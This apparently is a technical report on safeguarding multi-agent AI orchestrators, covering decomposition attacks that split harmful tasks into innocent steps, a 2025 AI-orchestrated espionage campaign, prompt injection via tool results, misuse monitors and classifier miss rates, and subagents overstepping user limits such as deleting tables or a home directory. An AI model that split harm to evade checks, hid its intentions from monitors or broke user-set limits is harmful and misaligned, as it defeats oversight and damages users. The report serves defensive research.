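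There is direct evidence that a model can judge complete plans, though it comes from household robots and similar machines. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step seems safe given the room's initial state, but together they may cause a fire. The paper's small detector receives the instruction, a picture of the surroundings and the full plan. It was right about 87% of the time on test sets in which half the plans were unsafe.

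A checker that sees the whole task can still miss the harm if it is unsuited to the job. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested general-purpose safety classifiers on harmful tasks broken into innocent-looking steps. Given only the first step, no classifier flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, the best one flagged 27%.

A designer could instead try to make the orchestrator itself more careful, for example by warning it that it will be held responsible for its subagents' actions. In *Delegated Misalignment*, such a warning cut DeepSeek's rate of fully executed harmful tasks from 77.6% to 22.4% but raised GPT-5's from 36.7% to 53.1%. A prompt like this therefore needs testing on the exact model that will receive it.

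Checking the plan requires one more model call and adds a short delay, and a false alarm holds up the entire job. The result also becomes outdated when the orchestrator changes its plan in response to what the subagents find.

Larger subtasks need no separate checker, but they have drawbacks. With a single 20-step brief, the orchestrator gets control back only at the end, whereas with ten short briefs it has nine chances to change course. Larger subtasks also leave less work to run in parallel. The only evidence for them here is the test on 80 tasks, so it seems better to first try writing a full plan and then dividing it.

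### Passing the original request to subagents

The results of the 43-task experiment suggest that the orchestrator should quote the user's request in every brief. This adds little text, since most requests are short, and it gives each subagent a chance to notice that its part doesn't fit the whole.

No experiment described here directly tests passing the request to a subagent, but a result from Zhou and colleagues bears on how to do it. They placed the same one-sentence warning either in the user's instruction or in an email on the screen. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out the harm in 7.6% of runs when the warning was in the instruction and in 58.3% when it was in the email. With reasoning on, the rates were 2.2% and 16.4%. Whether the warning was the user's own or quoted by the user from someone else mattered much less. This suggests putting the request in the text of the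 brief rather than in a file that the subagent has to find.

Claude Code offers two ways to give subagents the user's request. When it runs non-interactively, a setting appends fixed text, which could be the request, to the system prompt of every subagent except forks. The second way is to use a fork, which already has the entire conversation. Anthropic now lets Claude start forks on its own by default, and says that a fork costs less than a fresh subagent for a task that needs the same context, because it reuses input that has already been processed.

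More context also brings risks. Every fork receives all of its parent's tools, including ones an ordinary subagent wouldn't get, along with any private details or injected instructions in the conversation. It is risky, for example, to give a customer's bank details to a subagent that reads unfamiliar web pages. Quoting only the request avoids most of these risks, but the request may depend on something the user said earlier.

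A third arrangement gives the request to a checker without adding it to the subagent's context. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines each tool call before it runs. It receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed action, but not the agent's reasoning. If the guard fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. This arrangement requires an extra model call for every action.

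### Checking again when new facts appear

Even a good first check can't account for facts that nobody has found yet. In the spa example, the request to book a session for Mei Lin looks fine until an agent has read both pages.

The simplest way to check again is to ask the agent just before an action it can't undo. Zhou and colleagues did this at the final confirmation, asking DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash whether it should carry out the action on the page. Harmful confirmations fell by only 5.3 percentage points with reasoning off and 11.5 with it on. The model answered that it should stop in 29–45% of the harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the current site, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email.

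The models did far better when the researchers asked them a separate question, showed them the email, the item, the form and the review page together, and let them reason. They answered "stop" in 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. When the same models acted on the same pages, they carried out 18–51% of the harms. The second check therefore needs to be a separate judgement, with the earlier facts supplied again.

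Delegation makes those facts harder to collect. If one subagent reads Mei Lin's record and another reads the page about the hot tub, neither has both facts, and the orchestrator has both only if each subagent reports the one it found. The orchestrator could ask for such details in its briefs, but it would have to know in advance which ones might matter. Alternatively, the harness could gather the relevant pages from the subagents' logs.

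Checking at every step is more thorough, but it can block many ordinary tasks. Ding and colleagues tried MirrorGuard, which monitors the screen and the agent's reasoning throughout a task. On 50 difficult OS-Blind tasks, it reduced the attack success rate of a small open-weight agent, EvoCUA-8B, from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks in a separate set. For most jobs, it would make more sense to repeat the check only when a subagent reports something that changes the plan, and before any action that the system can't reverse.

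## Finding a harmful aim spread over harmless requests

The checks described so far assume that the orchestrator receives the whole task at once. A person who intends harm can split the task and hand over one part at a time. Suppose an employee of the small company wants to sell its customer records. On Monday the employee asks the orchestrator which tables hold contact details, on Wednesday asks it to export one of those tables as a spreadsheet, and on Friday asks it to put the week's spreadsheets in a folder that a partner firm can open. Each request starts a new conversation and is ordinary office work.

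When the orchestrator splits a request, as in OS-Blind, the full request still exists, and the system can check it or pass it on. When a harmful aim is spread over separate harmless requests, nobody writes a full request. The only evidence of the aim is the sequence, so the system has to keep earlier requests and judge them together with each new one.

### How agents respond to whole and split tasks

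*Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, measures how much less often agents refuse a harmful task when it arrives in parts. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a test environment with databases, a code repository, file storage and chat. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

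Three general-purpose safety classifiers labeled about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks harmless when given each one alone. The strictest flagged about 53. Even if each flagged subtask belonged to a different task, a filter based on that classifier would have interrupted only about a fifth of the tasks.

The researchers gave seven models each task twice, once whole and once in parts. They cleared the conversation between parts, so only the changes in files and databases carried over. In the table, a split task counts as refused if the agent refused any part, and any task counts as completed only if the agent caused the entire harmful outcome.

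| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

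Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused split tasks more often than the other models and completed fewer than most of them did. Refusals account for only about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's uncompleted split tasks and a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the rest, the agent tried and got something wrong, and designers can't count on such errors as a safeguard as models improve. The researchers ran the four larger models (the first three in the table and GLM-5.3) only once, so small differences between them mean little.

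A control experiment shows why someone would split a task. A small Llama model, modified to remove its tendency to refuse, accepted all 253 tasks when given them whole but completed none. Someone with only a weak, unguarded model therefore still needs a stronger one, and stronger models usually refuse the whole task.

The agents in these results had no memory of earlier parts, and no monitor read the parts together. The results therefore don't show how well a check on the whole sequence would work.

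### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have already used this approach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

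The group's software used Claude as an orchestrator, which divided each intrusion into technical jobs for Claude subagents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also falsely claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. So one agent, unlike those in DecompBench, may have seen a fairly large part of the work, but with a false explanation for it. This case can't separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of the lie.

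Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, after some of the intrusions had succeeded, and writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect such operations earlier. The company doesn't disclose which signal raised the alarm or how many accounts the group used, so others can't derive a detection threshold from this case.

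### What to keep from earlier requests

The simplest design is a sequential monitor, proposed by Yueh-Han and colleagues in 2025, a separate model that follows the requests in a conversation and judges what they amount to together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested a version that reads the whole conversation so far each time a new message arrives. But a monitor that starts over with every conversation would miss the connection between the employee's three requests, which came on three different days.

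The record therefore has to be tied to the user. It could hold each user's most recent requests, but only as many as a language model can read at once. If the record holds 30 requests and the employee sends 40 a day, Monday's question about contact details is gone by Wednesday. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that such a record works when a large share of a user's requests are harmful but fails when many harmless ones come between them.

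One proposal is to keep the most suspicious requests instead of the latest. A small classifier scores how suspicious each request is as it arrives, and the system keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old they are. A model then reads these along with the new request and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system blocks the user's further requests.

Brown and colleagues compared the designs by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 with the record. With a small classifier as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the record helps little without a model that can reason about it.

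False alarms remained a serious problem. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13–19% of alarms were correct. That was still far better than judging each request separately, where 1.5% of alarms were correct if one request in 100 was harmful. These percentages depend on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test, so they are not false-alarm rates and may be different in a real system.

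This design also assumes that the parts of a harmful task look at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests. If a classifier labels 97% of the parts harmless, as in DecompBench, the record may fill up with ordinary requests instead. The employee's question about which tables hold contact details might never enter it.

Keeping everything wouldn't solve this either, because the judge still has to recognise what the parts add up to. The classifiers in *AgentHazard* missed most harmful tasks even when given all the steps. Three versions of one classifier, the largest 13 times the size of the smallest, all flagged 15–17% of the harmful tasks, which suggests that their training limits them more than their size. Pramod and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more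 history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they built up caught it.

### When to judge the sequence

An alarm can correctly identify harm but come too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to measure the timing of alarms, covering both split tasks and prompt injections. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completed the harm. In one transcript, the agent decides at message 25 to send a deceptive email, and at message 68 it mails out the stolen passwords. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the passwords from being sent.

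The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. Their proposed monitors, which judge the agent's actions instead of the wording of the conversation, reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. However, every monitor was poor at timing its first alarm, so an AUC measured over whole transcripts is a poor guide to how much harm a monitor would prevent. The transcripts are also artificial, since one language model wrote both the agent's messages and the tool results.

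An orchestrator has two natural times to judge the sequence, when a new request arrives and just before an irreversible action. In the example, the second check would come just before the spreadsheets go into the shared folder. By then, the record contains all three requests and the harness has data on who can open the folder.

Judging more often takes more computation, since each judgement needs another model call. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less. A small classifier reads the working model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and carries information forward from one word fragment to the next. When at most 5% of harmless test runs could be flagged, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running it on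 one additional graphics processor reduced the system's output speed by 0.6%. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks, and it covers one run at a time, so it can't replace a record of earlier requests.

### Work spread over several accounts or providers

A record for each user can miss a harmful aim if one person spreads the requests over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups requests by content instead. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the group of earlier requests with the most similar vectors, whichever accounts they came from. When a request is suspicious enough, or a group has collected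 enough suspicious requests, a second model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new request. This second model rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay.

The researchers hid attacks among ordinary conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81–87% of the attacks and refused at least one request in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66% and the monitor 55%, at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. An attack counted as caught once the system refused any harmful request, so parts of it may already have succeeded. Real services probably have a far higher share of harmless traffic, and the researchers report that the system's advantage over the monitor narrows as harmless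 traffic grows.

Two months of deliberate attacks on the system also showed that a longer memory isn't always better. Ambiguous entries stayed in the groups too long and caused many false alarms, so the researchers changed how the system stores and selects evidence.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, use no account information. They trained a small model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when the topics differ. If a new request nearly repeats one the system has already judged, the earlier decision stands. Otherwise, the system refuses the request if it lies close enough to an earlier one from any user. The system caught at least one part of 77% of harmful aims while refusing fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first refusal came, on average, between the second and third part. Requiring three similar earlier requests before refusing lowered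 the share caught to 51%.

That result depends on the harmful parts differing from what other people ask. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when ordinary users make the same requests as an attacker whose accounts the service can't link, no defence they tested both stopped attacks and kept false alarms low. They suggest more reliable ways to link identities or a cost for opening new accounts, though stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

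A company that runs its own orchestrator has an advantage here over a model provider, because its employees sign in and their requests act on the same few databases. The harness can group requests by the data they touch as well as by person, which would connect the three requests about customer contacts even if three colleagues had sent them. The parts in DecompBench were also connected through the files and records they changed. None of these experiments tested a record organised this way.

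Such a record covers only the systems that supply its data. If the employee takes the spreadsheet home and continues with another company's model, neither company has the full sequence. Anthropic notes that it can observe only the use of Claude. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that monitoring may be limited or absent when people run downloadable models on their own machines.

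### Ordinary projects that resemble harmful ones

The company's move to a new database shows how easily a monitor could mistake legitimate work for an attack. The agents read every customer record, copy all of them to an unfamiliar server, delete the original table and then email 4,000 people. Someone who saw only that list might suspect a theft followed by an attempt to destroy the evidence. Security work is even harder to judge because, as Alfano and colleagues point out, a model that helps a defender secure a system can also help someone break into it. The espionage group took advantage of this overlap by claiming to do defensive work.

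Innocent users with long projects are particularly likely to be flagged by mistake. The 30 most suspicious requests out of 400 will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious out of 40, even if the user is innocent in both cases. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to flag the people who use the system most. Comparing users with others who have sent a similar number of requests would reduce this problem.

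Facts from outside the conversation can settle many of these cases. The harness could check whether the company owns the new server and whether a manager has approved the move. A claim in the request is weaker evidence, since the espionage group made such a claim too. Because most alarms may be false, it makes sense to hold the next irreversible action and ask a person about it before blocking the user.

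### The privacy cost of long records

All these monitors need information that a system might otherwise delete. The espionage campaign kept its context across sessions spanning several days, so a record that expires each night would lose the connection between them. But the longer the system keeps requests, the more private information it holds about people and the more a thief could gain by stealing the record.

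The amount of data stored depends on the design. A list of 30 requests per user is small, but those requests are chosen because they look suspicious. They may concern an illness, a legal dispute or a complaint about a manager, so the list could collect some of an innocent person's most sensitive questions. *TwinGate* stores two vectors for every request from every user. Vectors are harder to read than text, but they have to preserve much of its meaning for the matching to work.

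Comparing accounts also means that one person's requests can affect how the system treats another. A user may get a refusal because a stranger asked something similar, and anyone who reviews that refusal may have to read the stranger's conversation. Keeping a separate record for each user avoids this but misses work spread over several accounts.

For a company's own orchestrator, a reasonable compromise is to keep detailed records only for requests that touch sensitive data, such as the customer table, and to delete them after a fixed period. That period should be at least as long as a typical project, since a harmful project can proceed just as slowly. An attacker can still avoid detection by waiting for the records to expire, but a longer period makes the attack slower.

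## Checking each brief and each return

After a request passes the first check, the orchestrator writes briefs and its subagents start to act on them. Each brief replaces the user's words with the orchestrator's, so a check at this stage must establish whether the user approved the task in the brief.

### Why a brief looks like the user's own instruction

A language model's input has labelled parts, including one for messages from the user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of a user's instructions. A subagent receives its brief in the part for user messages, so it tends to accept everything in the brief as approved.

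*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. When the database subagent deletes a table, it may log in with a password that identifies the company's software, not the person who made the request. The server can confirm that the password is valid, but not that the user wanted the deletion.

A checker can make the same mistake. *Ajar* (2026) tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular actions. Auto mode refused some of the actions when the instruction was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when it was in the user's message. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but in a subagent, the orchestrator writes the message that appears as the user's.

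*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often delegation leads agents to do something the user has ruled out. Its 600 office tasks contain no attacks. In one, the user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments but to pay nobody without approval, though the agents have the tools to do both. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a forbidden action in 0.4% of tasks. The rate rose to 2.7% with one layer of orchestration and to 19.8% with three layers, which Claude Code allows by default.

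Part of the cause is that orchestrators drop or weaken the user's limits when they write briefs. In teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol, the brief that reached the acting subagent omitted or weakened the limit in 35–64% of tasks, depending on the team's structure. The subagents still overstepped in only 1.0% of tasks because they were cautious. With Sol as the orchestrator and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as the subagents, the rate rose to 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for teams made up only of Nano. A company that mixes models to save money may therefore end up with a riskier team than if it used either model throughout.

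In other teams, the subagents received the limit intact but still broke it. With three layers of Qwen3.7 Plus, 33.5% of tasks included a forbidden action, but the limit had been lost or weakened in only 1.3%. A language model judged whether the limit had been lost or weakened. In a test sample, it found 83% of the losses that people had identified, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the gap. Comparing briefs with the request would therefore help when Sol omits a limit, but only a check on actions can stop Qwen subagents from breaking a limit they received.

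### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode first checks each action against fixed rules. Agents can normally read files and edit them inside the project folder without further review, and the user's own rules may allow or forbid other actions. Anthropic suspends any rule that would let agents run arbitrary code or start subagents unchecked, so the classifier reviews briefs. It also reviews most shell commands and network requests.

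The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. Most actions pass here, which keeps cost and delay low. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to prompting the user.

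The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose, because it might lead the classifier to approve an action, and tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the prose and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

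Withholding tool results can make the classifier miss forbidden actions. Suppose the database subagent lists the tables on the old server and then runs a command that deletes table 17. The classifier gets the number but not the list, so it can't tell that table 17 holds the customer records. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with nine models as checkers in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Even when the request stated which computing jobs the agent could cancel, the checkers missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. The test included no planted instructions, so it didn't measure how well withholding tool results protects against them.

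Claude Code makes up for some of this by giving the classifier selected facts. For example, when a command could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code checks whether any exist and tells the classifier. A company can also attach its own notes to a tool result for the classifier to read.

The agent reads tool results, so a separate scanner examines them first. If a result seems to contain planted instructions, the scanner adds a warning to the agent's context.

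### The check on the brief

The orchestrator starts a subagent with a tool call that contains the brief, so the classifier can read the brief alongside the user's messages. If the classifier blocks the call, the subagent doesn't start.

In the running example, the orchestrator's brief also tells the subagent to delete the old customer table. By default, auto mode blocks the deletion of a stored resource that Claude didn't create unless the user has named it. The user never mentioned deleting the old table, so the classifier should block this brief. The orchestrator could then send a new brief that only asks for a copy, or ask the user about the old table.

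If the classifier lets the brief through, the later check on the deletion command becomes weaker. That check requires the user to have named the table, but inside the subagent the brief counts as the user's message, and it names the table. The two checks are therefore not independent, and multiplying their miss rates would make the system look safer than it is.

The check on the brief is also better suited to catching additions than omissions. Suppose the user wrote "keep the old table until I've looked at the new one", but the orchestrator's brief tells a subagent only to move the customer records to the new server. Nothing in this brief looks dangerous. Auto mode treats a limit stated by the user as a reason to block an action, but it finds the limit by rereading the conversation. The limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and it may never have been in a subagent's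 conversation, which begins with the brief. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action, which also applies to subagents.

### The check on the return

When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and its report before the orchestrator reads the report. This check is needed because a subagent can do harm even when its brief is harmless. The database subagent might be told to copy the table, then read the planted text in a customer's notes field and send the whole table to an outside address. The classifier might allow that transfer if it judged the command alone, but recognise it as theft after reviewing the full sequence of actions.

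If the classifier flags the report, or a separate safety system blocks the classifier's review, Claude Code still delivers the report with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code includes a note that the orchestrator should verify the work before relying on it.

There are good reasons to warn the orchestrator instead of discarding the report. Discarding it would not undo the subagent's actions, and the orchestrator needs the report to limit the damage, for example by telling the user that customer data has left the company. Without a report, the orchestrator might treat this as an ordinary failure and start another subagent, which would read the same planted text. If the alarm is false, discarding the report would waste the subagent's work, whereas an unnecessary warning does little harm.

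The drawback is that the suspicious text still enters the orchestrator's context, and protection depends on the orchestrator heeding the warning. If it ignores the warning, the result is the "detection without consequence" described earlier. A designer who doesn't want to rely on the orchestrator for this could have the harness hold the next irreversible action until a person has read the warning. In the running example, that action would be the email to 4,000 customers.

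Some companies already don't let the classifier approve such actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve anything that communicates with other people, such as emails.

### The published error rates

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

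| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can lift blocks but not add them. This can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. Per 10,000 harmless actions, the number of blocks falls from about 850 to about 40, but the share of overeager actions that get through more than doubles. A company with a few very sensitive actions might prefer to use the first stage alone for them.

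Anthropic doesn't report these figures separately for briefs or returns, so a designer can't assume that the check on the brief catches 83% of bad briefs. The 17% figure is also based on only 52 cases and on a classifier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that Anthropic has since replaced with Sonnet 5.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrote the code's shared history. Asking for a clean-up doesn't amount to consent to overwriting the history.

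A classifier could make the same mistake with the customer records. A user who says "Move the records to a new database" has consented to copying them, but the classifier might treat "move" as permission to delete the originals. Anthropic wrote that it had tried to fix this problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but had found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to its current documentation, an approval has to name both the action and the specific detail that makes it dangerous. For instance, a user who tells Claude that it may overwrite history also has to say on which branch.

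Independent tests with vague requests have produced far higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear permitted targets. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of all changes were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions that it did judge.

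Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84. Each checker judged only its own product's agent, so these figures don't rank the checkers. They are also a limited measure of the checkers' judgement, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that the checkers hadn't been given. These rules, such as one that allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

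A stronger model didn't solve the problem. In a repeat test on the same actions, Codex's checker missed 77 of 84, and a stronger OpenAI model missed 82. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

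Results did improve when the request included a sentence stating which objects the agent could change. Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with this sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. These sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's often won't be. Still, the result suggests that each brief should state its limits, such as "copy the customer table and leave the old one unchanged".

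### Checking actions against the original request

A statement of limits in the brief is only as reliable as the orchestrator that writes it. Xu and colleagues tested a version of an arrangement mentioned earlier, which avoids this dependence by giving the checker the user's original request. Before work begins, a separate agent reads the request and the list of available tools and writes a rule for each tool. The rule sets what the agents may use the tool for, and whether they may use it now, only after the user approves, or not at all. The harness keeps these rules outside the team and checks every tool call against them, however many handoffs came before it.

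In the running example, copying the customer table would be allowed immediately, but deleting the old table would need approval regardless of the brief, because the request doesn't mention deleting it.

This design reduced forbidden actions in all six model combinations the researchers tested but didn't eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the tasks required, lowered the average completion rate by 1.6 percentage points and used 6.6–19.3% more tokens.

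The researchers also tried passing the rules from agent to agent, letting each one tighten but not loosen them. This stopped all forbidden actions, but in the worst case it blocked 54.5% of the necessary calls and cut the completion rate by 36.3 percentage points. The agents couldn't foresee what later subagents would need, so they forbade too much. The central set of rules is clearly the better choice.

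Whenever a rule called for the user's approval, the test granted it automatically. A real user might have refused some of the forbidden actions that got through, but would also have had to answer each approval request.

### From an option to the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps, and its current documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Many users therefore rely on these checks without having chosen them.

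The main argument for the change is that people review such requests badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with Claude Code's usual permission requests, and the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Several subagents working at once produce more requests, so this fatigue is likely to be worse with an orchestrator.

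The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so careful reviewers would probably do better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to judge than the vague cases described above. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode beats routine clicking, but not that it beats an attentive expert.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

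Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on such systems. Moving the customer records is a high-stakes change, so the user could leave the copying to auto mode but personally approve the deletion of the old table.

### Automatic review in Codex

Codex has a similar feature, but it relies more on a sandbox, a set of enforced restrictions on which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When an agent needs to go beyond it, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow the action, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280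 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved all but seven of the other 720, and in four of those seven, Codex found a safer way to continue.

The reviewer also sees more than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, and it can look things up. It could therefore find out what table 17 contains, but it is also exposed to planted text and the agent's own arguments. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off in building monitors, since more context supports better decisions but raises the cost and the risk of prompt injection.

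As of May 2026, OpenAI's list of review triggers includes shell commands, network requests, file edits and visits to new websites that exceed the agent's existing permissions. It doesn't include briefs or returns.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections of the main kinds. The first figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real cases. The reviewer rates separately whether the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, and Yang and colleagues found a weakness in how it combines the two ratings. In one run with clearly stated limits, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but of medium risk. A designer who wants the user's limits to be binding must ensure that a low risk rating can't override them.

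Such a review also protects only users who turn it on. In July 2026, users reported that Codex had deleted their files, and Xu and colleagues describe a case in which a subagent erased most of a user's home directory after a request to clean up one project folder. They present it as a failure to preserve the user's limits during delegation. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a more ordinary explanation. He says the deletions most commonly happened when Codex ran without a sandbox or automatic review, and the model deleted the home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder.

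Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. Anthropic reports that when Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, Claude Code's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

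## Limiting what subagents can do

The checks described so far depend largely on a model's judgement, which planted text or a vague request can mislead. A fixed limit in the harness doesn't have this weakness. If the database subagent has no means of sending data outside the company, it can't leak the customer table, even if an attacker controls it completely and the orchestrator has approved the plan.

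*Bounded Agents* argues that the damage from a prompt injection depends on what the agent is permitted to do as well as on whether the model resists. An instruction to ask before deleting anything works only if the agent complies, whereas the harness can enforce a limit by refusing the deletion until a person approves it. But fixed limits can't judge whether a permitted action makes sense, so they complement a classifier rather than replace it.

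### Separate identities and tool lists

The most basic limit is to give each subagent its own list of tools and its own credentials for databases and other services. If every agent uses the same credentials, one hijacked subagent can do whatever any of them can. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated a system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked subagent could take all of them with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with credentials limited to its subtask. The gap depends on the size of the simulated system, so it doesn't predict the benefit in a real one, but it illustrates that a shared credential becomes more dangerous as a company connects more systems to it.

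Designers often have to limit subagents' rights themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agent teams, don't restrict delegated rights by default. Both researchers work for a company that sells such controls, but they note that the frameworks' developers don't claim to provide them. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* describes a hosting service that gives each agent its own identity and runs each session in an isolated sandbox, but the customer still has to decide what each identity may do.

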